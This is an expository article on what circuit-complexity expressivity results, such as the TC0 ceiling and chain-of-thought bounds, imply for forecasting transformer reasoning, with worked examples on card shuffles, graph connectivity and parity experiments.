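# What expressivity results imply for forecasting AI reasoning

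## What the theorems prove about transformers

An expressivity result is a theorem about what a neural network architecture can compute for some setting of its weights. It does not establish whether training would find those weights. Since about 2019, theorists have proved many such results for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A good share of them are negative, showing that no transformer of a given kind can solve certain problems once the input is long enough, whatever data it was trained on. These results appeal to forecasters of AI reasoning because they don't go out of date within months, as benchmark scores do. But each theorem holds only under its assumptions, which are easier to judge with some knowledge of how a transformer works.

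### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the model gets from text to the next token, in the terms the theorems use. The input layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. A stack of L layers then updates these vectors in a single forward pass, and the final vector at the last position determines the next token.

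Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, position i multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score between positions i and j is s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_key, where d_key is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores of position i into positive weights that add up to one:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Position i then receives the weighted average Σ_j α_ij v_j. In decoders, which generate text, this average includes only position i and earlier positions. The other part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

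A position in layer 5 needs the layer-4 vectors of the positions before it but nothing that other positions compute in layer 5, so all positions can do their layer-5 work at the same time. This design makes transformers fast to train on parallel chips, but it also limits the longest chain of operations in which each waits for the one before. The length of that chain is proportional to the number of layers, L, which stays the same when the prompt grows. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation whether the question has ten tokens or ten thousand, though the longer question requires more work in each round.

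Suppose someone lays five cards in a row, applies a long list of shuffles and asks for the final order. The obvious method applies one shuffle per round, so 80 rounds cover only about 80 shuffles. A better method combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines those pairs in pairs, and so on, which handles 1,000 shuffles in 10 rounds and a million in 20. The number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so this method suits only networks whose depth grows at the same rate. Circuit complexity studies questions such as whether any method could finish in a fixed number of rounds however long the list is, which is why so much of the theory of transformers borrows from it.

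### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of the values on its incoming wires, and the last gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Size corresponds to the amount of hardware, and depth to the running time on a machine with as many parallel processors as it needs. A threshold circuit may also contain MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study how size and depth grow with n across a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The circuit classes in the table all require polynomial size, meaning at most on the order of n^k gates for some fixed k.

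| Class | Definition | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Does a given name occur anywhere in a list? |
| TC0 | The same, plus MAJORITY gates | Did more than half of the voters say yes? Was the number of yes votes odd? |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; at most two inputs per gate | In what order are five cards after a long list of shuffles? |
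| L | A Turing machine (the standard abstract computer) with working memory proportional to log n | Is there a route between two stations when every line runs both ways? |
| NL | The same memory, but the machine may guess, and it succeeds if some run of guesses does | Is there a route between two addresses in a city of one-way streets? |
| P | A Turing machine whose running time is polynomial in n | Given some facts and a list of if-then rules, does a conclusion follow? |

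Each class contains the ones above it. The examples from NC1 downward are complete for their classes, which means that a method for solving the example could, after an easy translation, solve every problem in the class. David Barrington proved this for the five cards in 1986. A constant-depth threshold circuit for the cards would therefore put all of NC1 in TC0. Nobody has found such a circuit or proved that none exists. Theorists have proved that the first step in the table, from AC0 to TC0, adds problems, because no AC0 circuit can take a majority vote. They have not proved this for any other step.

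### The ceiling on a single pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves the bound on which most later work builds. It applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers in which, on an input of n tokens, every number has at most c·log n bits for some constant c. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute whatever such a transformer computes in one forward pass, so these log-precision transformers lie in the complexity class TC0.

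A function of c·log n bits has only 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs (with logarithms to base 2), so a circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can contain its complete lookup table. Lookup tables can therefore handle the multiplications, exponentials and divisions, each of which involves a few short numbers. The average inside attention sums over n positions at once, so its input is too long for a lookup table. Threshold circuits can compute it because their MAJORITY gates let them add n short numbers in constant depth and polynomial size, which circuits of only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do. Each layer thus adds a constant amount of depth, and the total for a fixed number of layers L is still constant. The n positions are processed in parallel, so they increase the circuit's size but not its depth.

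If TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass, or always determine what follows from a set of if-then rules. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, none can track the cards. Merrill and Sabharwal also conjecture that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will meet similar limits, though they call this speculative. If so, the parallelism that lets laboratories train at massive scale may also limit what one pass can compute.

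The bound concerns exact answers for large n. A transformer may easily solve small instances of any of these problems, and the theorem gives no threshold for "large". The theorem alone also doesn't rule out a model getting most of the long instances right. The bound is not loose, however, because *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that single-pass transformers with log precision can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the input length.

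### What the assumptions change

Precision is set at log n bits because attention spread evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which takes about log n bits to write down, or 20 bits for a million tokens. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, explains that with a fixed number of bits, these weights round down to zero on a long enough input. Li and colleagues proved that the upper bound on what transformers can compute then drops to AC0, and a transformer can no longer tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Real models compute with 16- or 32-bit numbers, so taken literally, the AC0 bound applies to them. Log precision is probably still the better guide at practical lengths, since log n is roughly 16 to 32 for inputs between 65,000 and 4 billion tokens. With unlimited precision, a single number can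 hold the entire input. Early proofs that transformers can simulate any computer relied on this assumption, which few theorists now regard as realistic.

Rounding is a smaller gap in the theory. The usual proofs of the TC0 bound assume that a transformer adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Actual hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 bound still holds under step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left the question open for floating-point numbers, which real models use.

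The upper bound also depends on the type of attention. Some proofs replace softmax with hard attention, in which a position reads only from the position with the highest score. Transformers that break ties by picking a single position stay within AC0, even at arbitrary rational precision. If tied positions share the weight equally, the transformer can count, and the upper bound returns to TC0. Results that look contradictory can therefore both be correct. For example, the overview by Strobl and colleagues includes a proof that hard-attention transformers cannot recognise strings with an odd number of ones, and a construction of a softmax transformer that can.

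If the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, a circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, no algorithm can take n ones as input and decide whether the nth computer program eventually halts, but a circuit family can, because each circuit can have the one-bit answer for its length built in. Uniform families exclude this by requiring that a single program with little memory can print the circuit for any n. The 2023 bound holds for uniform TC0, which allows the comparison with L, NL and P. The uniform version is the natural one for forecasts about a trained model, since the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

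### What written steps add

The results above apply to a model that must answer at once. A decoder can also write intermediate tokens, its chain of thought, and read them back. Each token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer, where the model continues computing from it. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore carry out a chain of roughly T × L dependent steps, and T can grow with the problem. Contentless padding tokens don't extend this chain because they carry no result.

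Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, enclose the gain between two bounds. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n), and CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²) up to logarithmic factors.

TIME and SPACE stand for what a Turing machine can compute within a given amount of time or memory. A transformer that writes t steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine. A Turing machine with t cells of memory can compute anything such a transformer can, and so can one that runs for roughly t² + n² steps.

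A transformer can imitate a machine that recognises a regular language by writing a number of tokens that grows linearly with the input. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one reading from left to right. The five cards are an example with 120 states, one for each order. The transformer writes down the machine's state after each input symbol. To produce the next state, it reads the current state from its latest token, finds the next input symbol by attention, and looks up the transition with a feed-forward network. It produces the answer after n + 1 written tokens.

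Finding the right symbol is difficult because the transformer has no direct access to whole-number positions. It can only compute fractions such as 1/i by averaging over the tokens so far, and the denominator is different at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the layer-norm hash, which maps a pair (x, y) to the vector (x, y, −x, −y), scaled to length one. For positive y, the result depends only on the ratio of x to y, so x/i paired with 1/i gives the same vector at every position i. Two of these vectors have an inner product of 1 when the underlying numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can pick out an exact match.

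A transformer can simulate a full Turing machine by the same method. Each token it writes records one step of the machine, including the new state, the symbol written and the direction moved. To read the current tape cell, the transformer adds up all past moves to find the machine's position, finds the most recent earlier step at that position, and takes the symbol written then. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can therefore solve every problem in P, and by the upper bound they can solve no others. This was the first exact match between a class of transformers and a standard complexity class. Ordinary graph search solves the one-way streets problem in a quadratic number of steps, though fewer might be enough.

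Chains of logarithmic length are disappointing by comparison. Merrill and Sabharwal show that they stay within L, and report no concrete reasoning problem on which they would help. Li and colleagues argue for a tighter upper bound. A chain of c·log n tokens, each drawn from a fixed vocabulary, has only polynomially many possible versions, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is the one the model would have generated. A wider circuit can therefore match any serial power that a short chain adds, and the whole computation stays in TC0 (or in AC0, for a transformer with constant precision).

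The main theorem of Li and colleagues concerns circuits instead of Turing machines. A transformer of constant depth and constant precision, whose vectors have length proportional to log n, can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates in T written steps. Each step computes one gate. The position encoding stores the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs, attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward network combines them and writes the result. This construction needs one step per gate even when the circuit is shallow and many gates could be computed in parallel. A companion theorem shows how to avoid this inefficiency. With log precision and vectors of polynomial length, T written steps solve exactly the problems that a circuit can solve with on the order of T + 1 gates, where a single gate may be a whole TC0 computation. This formalizes the intuition that each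 written token gives the transformer one more forward pass.

| Written steps | Enough for | Ceiling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All of TC0, if vectors may grow polynomially (Li and colleagues) | TC0 (Merrill and Sabharwal) | A majority vote |
| About log n | No concrete problem known to gain | L (Merrill and Sabharwal); TC0 (Li and colleagues) | None |
| About n | Every regular language; all linear-time Turing machines (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Memory proportional to n, and roughly n² time | Five shuffled cards |
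| About n² | All quadratic-time Turing machines (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Memory proportional to n², and roughly n⁴ time | One-way streets |
| Polynomial in n | All of P (Merrill and Sabharwal) | P | If-then rules |
| T, with separate weights for each n | Any circuit with T gates (Li and colleagues) | P/poly, the problems with polynomial-size circuits, when T is polynomial | All of the above |

The last row differs from the others in its uniformity. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal construct single transformers that work for all lengths. To do this, they use an architecture that differs slightly from commercial ones. A position cannot attend to itself, attention weights the top-scoring positions equally, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input instead of the whole. An earlier version of their paper described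 the normalisation as standard, until the computer scientist David Chiang noticed the mismatch. The ceilings hold with or without these adjustments.

A ceiling limits every transformer of the given kind, including any that training could produce. A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may never find them.

### The conjectures underneath

Most of the separations here are conditional. Nobody has proved that one forward pass cannot track the five cards, only that if it can, then TC0 = NC1, which would astonish most complexity theorists. Different forecasts depend on different conjectures. The claim that a chain of logarithmic length cannot handle one-way streets requires L ≠ NL if we use L as the upper bound on such chains, but only TC0 ≠ NL if we accept the tighter bound of TC0. The claim that one pass cannot solve linear equations requires TC0 ≠ P. This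 is a much safer assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1, because it is false only if constant-depth threshold circuits can solve every problem in P. Even so, it was still unproved when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey in August 2026.

In autumn 2026 AI systems proved a series of major results in complexity theory, so we can no longer assume that these questions will stay open for long. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in early October. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, highlights a proof among them that random choices don't let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. As the blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size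 to compute the permanent, which is the determinant without its minus signs.

None of these results settles whether TC0 equals NC1. The VP ≠ VNP proofs concern algebraic circuits, while the separations that matter for transformers concern Boolean circuits. As of early December 2026, there is no known report of a proof in either direction, but results are arriving by the hundred, so this does not confirm that the question is still open.

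P versus NP is open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson disagrees, and in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) he now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, so such a proof would show, without further assumptions, that no polynomial-length chain of thought solves every instance of an NP-complete problem such as Boolean satisfiability.

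Merrill and Sabharwal note that a linear number of written steps is not enough for a transformer to recognize all context-free languages (the class behind most programming-language grammars) unless those languages can be parsed in roughly quadratic time. The best parsers they cite run in about the time of matrix multiplication. In the autumn, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so this approach to parsing can't get below about n^2.25, which is slower than quadratic.

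The same OpenAI paper gives some idea of how far proofs about ordinary circuits have come. Its lower bound for deciding whether all items in a list differ is on the order of n times a small power of log n. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports it as the first bound of its kind to exceed linear size, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a machine-checked translation to standard Boolean circuits. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require ruling out threshold circuits of every polynomial size, including n² and n^100. The comparison is a little unfair, because those circuits have constant depth and the new bound covers circuits of any depth, but the gap is wide.

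Expert beliefs had a mixed record this year. VP ≠ VNP was proved, as nearly everyone expected, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular strengthening of P ≠ NP, turned out to be false, as did the common guess that the matrix multiplication exponent was 2. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Forecasters should probably treat TC0 ≠ NC1 as likely but not certain. If it were false, a transformer with some fixed number of layers could track five cards through any number of shuffles, although it might need many layers and an enormous width.

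A few limits can be proved without any conjecture. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, so a constant-precision transformer must fail at parity on long inputs, and letting it write out polynomially many steps makes it more powerful. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0 under a strict notion of uniformity, and a later bound listed by Strobl and colleagues places log-precision transformers inside that strict version of TC0. Together, the two theorems show that a log-precision transformer cannot compute the permanent in one pass. This is of little use to a forecaster, since hardly anyone expected an efficient method for the permanent.

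In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu studied a task closer to ordinary reasoning, applying L functions one after another. They proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a decoder with L layers needs vectors that grow polynomially with the input to do this, and that chain of thought makes some tasks far easier. Because the result limits width, it does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1. The proof also depends on masking. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that a comparable bound for encoders, in which every position can draw on the whole input, would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, where the usual techniques fail.

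## Turning a theorem into a testable forecast

An expressivity theorem is about whether a fixed network can answer every input exactly, however long the input gets. A forecaster usually wants to know how often some future model will succeed on tasks of ordinary size. Kolaitis and Sengupta call unbounded length a "useful abstraction", since a real model has a context window, a maximum input length of perhaps 256,000 tokens. Users rarely send the worst possible input, and they often tolerate some errors. Laboratories also change the network, or let it write more before it answers.

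Few researchers have tried to close this gap. *Theory of Neural Language Models*, by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, reports on discussions among about thirty theorists who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in July 2025. One working group noted that in most sciences a theory yields hypotheses, experiments test them, and the results revise the theory. The group agreed that this loop is "not yet well established" for language models.

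### Five steps

A theorem can still lead to a forecast that might turn out wrong:

1. Name the limited resource, such as layers, width or written tokens, and hold the others fixed.
2. Name a family of problems with a size parameter n, such as lists of n shuffles.
3. Take from the theorem how fast the resource must grow with n.
4. Measure the constant on trained models, because the constants in a proof belong to one particular construction.
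5. Say in advance what observation would refute the forecast.

The best worked example is *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), in which Merrill and Sabharwal asked what a transformer gains if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

### Why doubling the input costs only a few layers

Their method for regular languages is the repeated pairing that handled a million shuffles in 20 rounds. It works because each input symbol acts as a function from the machine's states to its states. There are finitely many such functions, and composing them is associative, so any grouping of neighbours gives the same result as long as their order is kept.

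At the start, every position holds the function for its own symbol. In each round, every second active position uses attention to fetch the function held by the active position before it. The feed-forward network then looks up the composition of the two functions, and the other positions become inactive. After k rounds, each remaining position holds the combined effect of 2^k symbols, so about log₂ n rounds cover an input of n symbols. A final position collects any leftover blocks.

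The awkward part is working out which positions stay active. Each must determine whether the number of active positions up to and including itself is even, and Merrill and Sabharwal prove that seven layers are enough to divide small whole numbers and find the remainder. A looped transformer, which reuses the same layers in every round, then needs eight layers per round. A standard transformer can have different weights in each layer, which simplifies the bookkeeping and cuts the cost to four. In total it needs

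4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

for n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Going from 100 symbols to 200 costs four more layers, and so does going from 100,000 to 200,000. By this formula 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.)

For graph connectivity, the one-way streets problem, the pairing applies to path lengths. Let B_k(i, j) be true if some path of at most 2^k edges leads from i to j. Then B_{k+1}(i, j) is true exactly when B_k(i, m) and B_k(m, j) are both true for some midpoint m. One layer checks every triple (i, m, j), and a second checks whether any midpoint works for each pair (i, j). Each doubling of the path length therefore takes two layers, and a graph with n vertices needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers.

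By that count, 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion vertices. But the construction also uses one padding token for every triple of vertices, or n³ in all, which is about 10^28 for a graph that size. A window of 256,000 tokens has room for only about 63 vertices at any depth. The limiting resource is therefore context length, which a forecast based on the layer count would leave out.

Width or the number of written steps would have to grow faster than depth to solve the same problem. If depth stays fixed and width grows only polynomially, the transformer remains in TC0. Under the usual conjectures, tracking the shuffles at fixed depth therefore requires width to grow faster than any polynomial, or the number of written steps to grow faster than log n, with a full forward pass for each step.

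The theorems do not prove that log n layers are necessary, and a number that grows more slowly might be enough. For other problems, such as the one about if-then rules, logarithmic depth is not enough unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution.

### What the experiment measured

Merrill and Sabharwal then trained standard transformers to track the 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps. This group, called A5, is already as hard as the full five-card problem in the sense of being complete for NC1. At every position the model had to output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. In one series of models the width was 512 and the depth ranged from 6 to 24 layers. In the other the depth was 6 and the width ranged from 128 to 1,024. Each model saw 100 million sequences. For each setting the authors took the best of at least three runs and recorded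 n*, the last position at which accuracy was still 95% or more. Two lines fit the results well:

layers = 4.8 log₂ n* − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n* = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

So doubling the list of shuffles required about five more layers, while doubling the width let the model track about seven more shuffles. According to the first line, a 24-layer model of width 512 can track about 310 shuffles. According to the second, a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to do the same. That width is a wild extrapolation from four data points, but it suggests that width is a very poor substitute for depth.

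The measured slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the proof, but the totals are further apart. For 128 shuffles, the construction uses 33 layers and the fitted line gives 18. Some of this difference arises because the proof requires exact answers, while the experiment accepted 95%. Training may also have found a method that needs fewer layers. A forecaster who took the constants from the proof would have considerably underestimated these models, which is the reason for step 4.

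Extending the first line suggests that a 36-layer model trained in the same way should track about 1,800 shuffles. This forecast would be wrong if the best of several runs got stuck at 400 or reached 20,000, but neither result would contradict the theorem. The forecast about width would be wrong if the number of shuffles six-layer models could track grew in proportion to their width.

The training procedure favoured the theory. Long sequences were too hard to learn from directly, so each model trained on sequences of length 2, then 4, and so on, up to 128 in the early runs and 512 in the later ones. Taking the best run also shows the performance training can reach, which may be well above the usual result.

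### Worst cases and typical cases

A theorem that no fixed transformer solves a problem implies only that each one fails on some inputs. How common those inputs are depends on the problem, and for the shuffles they are common. A standard trick from cryptography disguises any list of shuffles as a random one by inserting a random shuffle and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, then merging each with the shuffle beside it. A constant-depth method that was right on 95% of random lists could therefore solve any list by disguising it many times in parallel and taking the most common answer. This means random test sequences are about as hard as the worst ones, which makes the shuffles unusually well suited to this kind of forecast.

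Random graphs are much easier than worst-case graphs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a random 20-node graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they got almost no graph entirely right. They had learned a shortcut, guessing that two nodes with many neighbours are connected, which usually works on random graphs. A forecast of either success or failure would have been correct for only one of the two test sets.

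Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve graph connectivity when no shortest path is longer than 3^L, and that it can't handle longer paths if its weights are non-negative. In each layer, a node attends to nodes whose already-mapped neighborhoods overlap with its own and adds their information to its own, which triples its reach. Two layers therefore reach nine steps, exactly the length of the chains, so depth was not the obstacle. In training, two-layer and three-layer versions of the simplified model were over 99% accurate up to distances of 9 and 27 respectively, and unreliable beyond them.

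The models learned the shortcut because of their training data. When too many training graphs contain pairs of nodes joined by paths longer than the model can follow, the shortcut is the only way to get those pairs right, so training strengthens it. After Ye and colleagues removed such graphs, standard two-layer transformers learned a method that also worked on the chains.

### What can be expressed may not be learned

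Training cannot make a model compute a function if no setting of the model's weights computes it. Barcelo and colleagues apply this to models trained on short inputs, concluding that if no single transformer can recognise a language at every length, no training procedure can produce one that generalises to all lengths. If such a transformer does exist, it does not follow that training can produce it.

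Parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) is the clearest example, since transformers with layer normalisation can express it but fail to learn it. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how little of weight space computes parity. They count the strings on which no single bit flip would change the answer. Once inputs are long enough, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many such strings, but parity has none. The weights that compute parity therefore occupy zero volume, and random initialisation almost surely misses them. The paper concludes that parity is unlearnable for long inputs.

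Their theorem is asymptotic too. For long enough inputs, it also rules out reporting the first bit of a string and computing the parity of a few fixed positions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that small transformers do learn the parity task on short strings, but that at each length from 64 bits up, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

The same researchers ran the broadest test so far of whether such theories predict anything. They took seven theories of what transformers can do in one pass, used each to classify up to 19 tasks as easy or hard, and trained four-layer transformers on inputs of size 8 to 256. Treating everything in TC0 as easy gives 17 "easy" predictions and 2 "hard" ones. Both "hard" predictions were correct, but only 8 of the "easy" ones were. Across the seven theories, "hard" predictions were more accurate than "easy"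 ones, as one would expect if "easy" often means only that nobody has ruled the task out.

The correct predictions that a task would be hard are weaker evidence than they look. The two tasks were forms of graph connectivity, and the models already failed on graphs with eight nodes, which are too small for the TC0 bound to be a likely explanation. Several theories also predict that parity is hard, because transformers supposedly cannot express it on long inputs. But the trained models could not even fit their training data on eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this failure to optimisation.

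A theory can also wrongly predict that a task is hard if it leaves out something real transformers do. Three of the theories assume that attention passes along too little information to count votes, so they predict that majority is hard. Trained transformers learned it, and models trained on up to 32 votes generalised to 256. The most accurate theory, with 16 of 19 predictions correct, was C-RASP, a small programming language. Its programs translate directly into transformers, so a prediction that a task is easy comes with a construction. But C-RASP cannot express attention that depends on content, so it wrongly predicts that a basic retrieval task is hard, even though small transformers learned it.

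Training can be difficult even when simple solutions exist. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar discussed a small transformer that quickly learned either to copy a string or to write each symbol twice. When trained on both tasks together, it took about eight times as long to learn copying, unless it was first trained on copying alone. Which formal languages gradient descent can learn "remains wide open", according to *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026). *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) makes an early attempt at part of this question by using C-RASP programs to bound the number of training examples a transformer needs.

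### Which forecasts a theorem can support

| Forecast | What a theorem contributes |
|---|---|
| Minimum resources | A floor: if TC0 ≠ NC1, any fixed number of layers fails on long enough lists of shuffles |
| Growth with problem size | A rate: a constant number of extra layers is enough each time the list doubles |
| Ranking of architectures | An order on one family of problems, such as looped above fixed-depth transformers on shuffles; it may reverse on another family |
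| Date of a capability | Nothing, because the date depends on when someone supplies the resources and the training |
| Benchmark score | Very little, because benchmarks mix many kinds of task at sizes where the constants matter most |
| Overall ability | Nothing, because each theorem covers one family of problems |

A forecast must also specify the whole system, including whether reasoning is switched on. Altabaa and colleagues gave their tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, and these reliably solved only the tasks that amount to spotting one item in a list. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. A forecast of failure for a single pass would have been correct for the five models but would not have helped predict GPT-5's results.

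### Do asymptotic results matter at practical sizes?

Sceptics can object that a bounded context window allows only finitely many inputs, so some network could store every answer in a table. A theorem about unlimited lengths is therefore compatible with any behaviour at the lengths people use. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula strengthens the objection. At one shuffle per token, their 80-layer construction can handle more shuffles than a 256,000-token window holds, so the TC0 bound might never matter for such a model. Ye and colleagues add that their remedy for the training data depended on knowing the exact limit of 3^L. They could not have used a bound with an unspecified constant to decide which graphs to remove.

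The best reply to the lookup-table objection is that the table would need about 4 × 10^35 entries for lists of just 20 rearrangements from A5. The theorems help show which alternatives remain feasible as lists grow. The predicted patterns also appear at small sizes. Six-layer models failed to track the arrangement beyond about 23 shuffles, extra depth and width had the very different effects the theory implies, and the limits for connectivity appeared at distances of 9 and 27.

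An asymptotic theorem alone cannot predict where a model will start to fail. For small transformers trained on a single task, the evidence for the growth rates is good, and adding a measured constant turns them into usable forecasts. For large language models, that constant is unknown. The figure of 262,144 shuffles assumes that the model uses all 80 layers only for this task and that training produces the construction, but a language model also has to interpret the prompt and use the same weights for thousands of other tasks. Its real limit is probably far lower, and none of these experiments measured how that limit changes with depth.

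## Which tasks need step-by-step computation

Even without that constant, forecasters can predict a good deal from how the steps of a task depend on each other. Written reasoning should help most when a task is a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. It should help least when the steps are independent, or when the model only has to recall a fact. Designers of parallel algorithms have standard measures of how steps depend on each other.

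### Work and span

The work W of a computation is its total number of operations. Its span S, or serial depth, is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. On p processors, the running time T_p obeys

T_p ≥ max(W / p, S)

because p processors finish at most p operations per time step, and the operations in the longest chain must wait for each other. No number of processors can beat the span. A schedule that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready finishes within W/p + S steps, so the bound is nearly tight. Once p is well above W/S, extra processors hardly help.

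Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. Keeping a running total has a span of 1,023, so a second processor doesn't help. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes the same work but has a span of only 10.

So the span depends on the method. A task needs many dependent steps only if every method that uses polynomial work has a long span, which is very hard to prove. Without the limit on work, a table of all possible answers would give every task a tiny span.

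In a transformer, layers and written tokens add to the span (the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence), while width and the number of positions correspond to processors. Attention reads all positions at once, so a vote among n tokens counts as one step instead of log n.

### Five cards and eight swaps

Suppose cards A to E lie in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and finally 1 and 2 again. The obvious method writes down the order after each swap:

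ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → BCAED → DCAEB → DCEAB → ECDAB → EBDAC → BEDAC

Each order depends on the previous one, so both the work and the span are 8.

The tree method first describes each swap without mentioning any cards. The first swap becomes 21345, meaning that position 1 takes the card from position 2, position 2 takes the card from position 1, and the rest keep theirs. To combine an instruction p with a later instruction q, read the digits of q one by one and use each to pick a digit of p. For example, 21345 followed by 13245 gives 23145. All pairs in a round can be combined at the same time:

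| Round | Combined instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 23145; swaps 3–4: 42351; swaps 5–6: 42135; swaps 7–8: 51342 |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 43152; swaps 5–8: 54132 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 25413 |

Applying 25413 to ABCDE gives BEDAC, the same order as before. The work is still 8 (seven combinations and one application), but the span is 4. For 1,024 swaps the span falls from 1,024 to 11.

The tree works because the combined effect of any number of swaps still fits into five digits. Most computations don't have such a short summary. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, and describing how a series of its steps changes every state may take an entry for each one.

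The tree also saves steps only inside a forward pass, where one layer can combine many pairs at once. A model that wrote the tree out would write 1,023 combined instructions one after another, about as many steps as applying the 1,024 swaps in order.

Ordinary language models seem not to have learned the tree. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on puzzles in which people swap objects a few times. Guessing would score 33% with three objects, 20% with five and 14% with seven. Answering directly, Llama scored 33%, 16% and 16%, and Qwen 27%, 19% and 13%. With written steps, Llama scored 63%, 58% and 45%, and Qwen 82%, 84% and 74%. The models have 32 and 28 layers, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only 17 for eight swaps, so the TC0 bound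 can't explain the failures. More likely, the models never learned a one-pass method in training.

### Three degrees of seriality

| Span of the best known method | Example tasks |
|---|---|
| Constant | Looking up a name, adding two long numbers, taking a vote |
| About log n | Tracking five cards, evaluating a logical formula |
| Believed to exceed every fixed power of log n | Evaluating a circuit, finding the best plan in a general Markov decision process, simulating colliding balls exactly |

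Adding two numbers doesn't have to be done step by step, even though carries move from right to left. A position receives a carry exactly when the two digits at some position to its right sum to 10 or more and the two digits at each position in between sum to at least 9. Every position can check this at the same time.

A formula such as ((a AND b) OR c) AND d uses each intermediate result once. When the inputs are known, each further operation turns one bit into another, and such operations combine in pairs like swaps. Formulas with more branches need a more careful method, but a logarithmic span is still enough. A circuit, however, can feed one result into many later gates. Rewriting it as a formula means copying every reused part, which can make the formula exponentially larger than the circuit.

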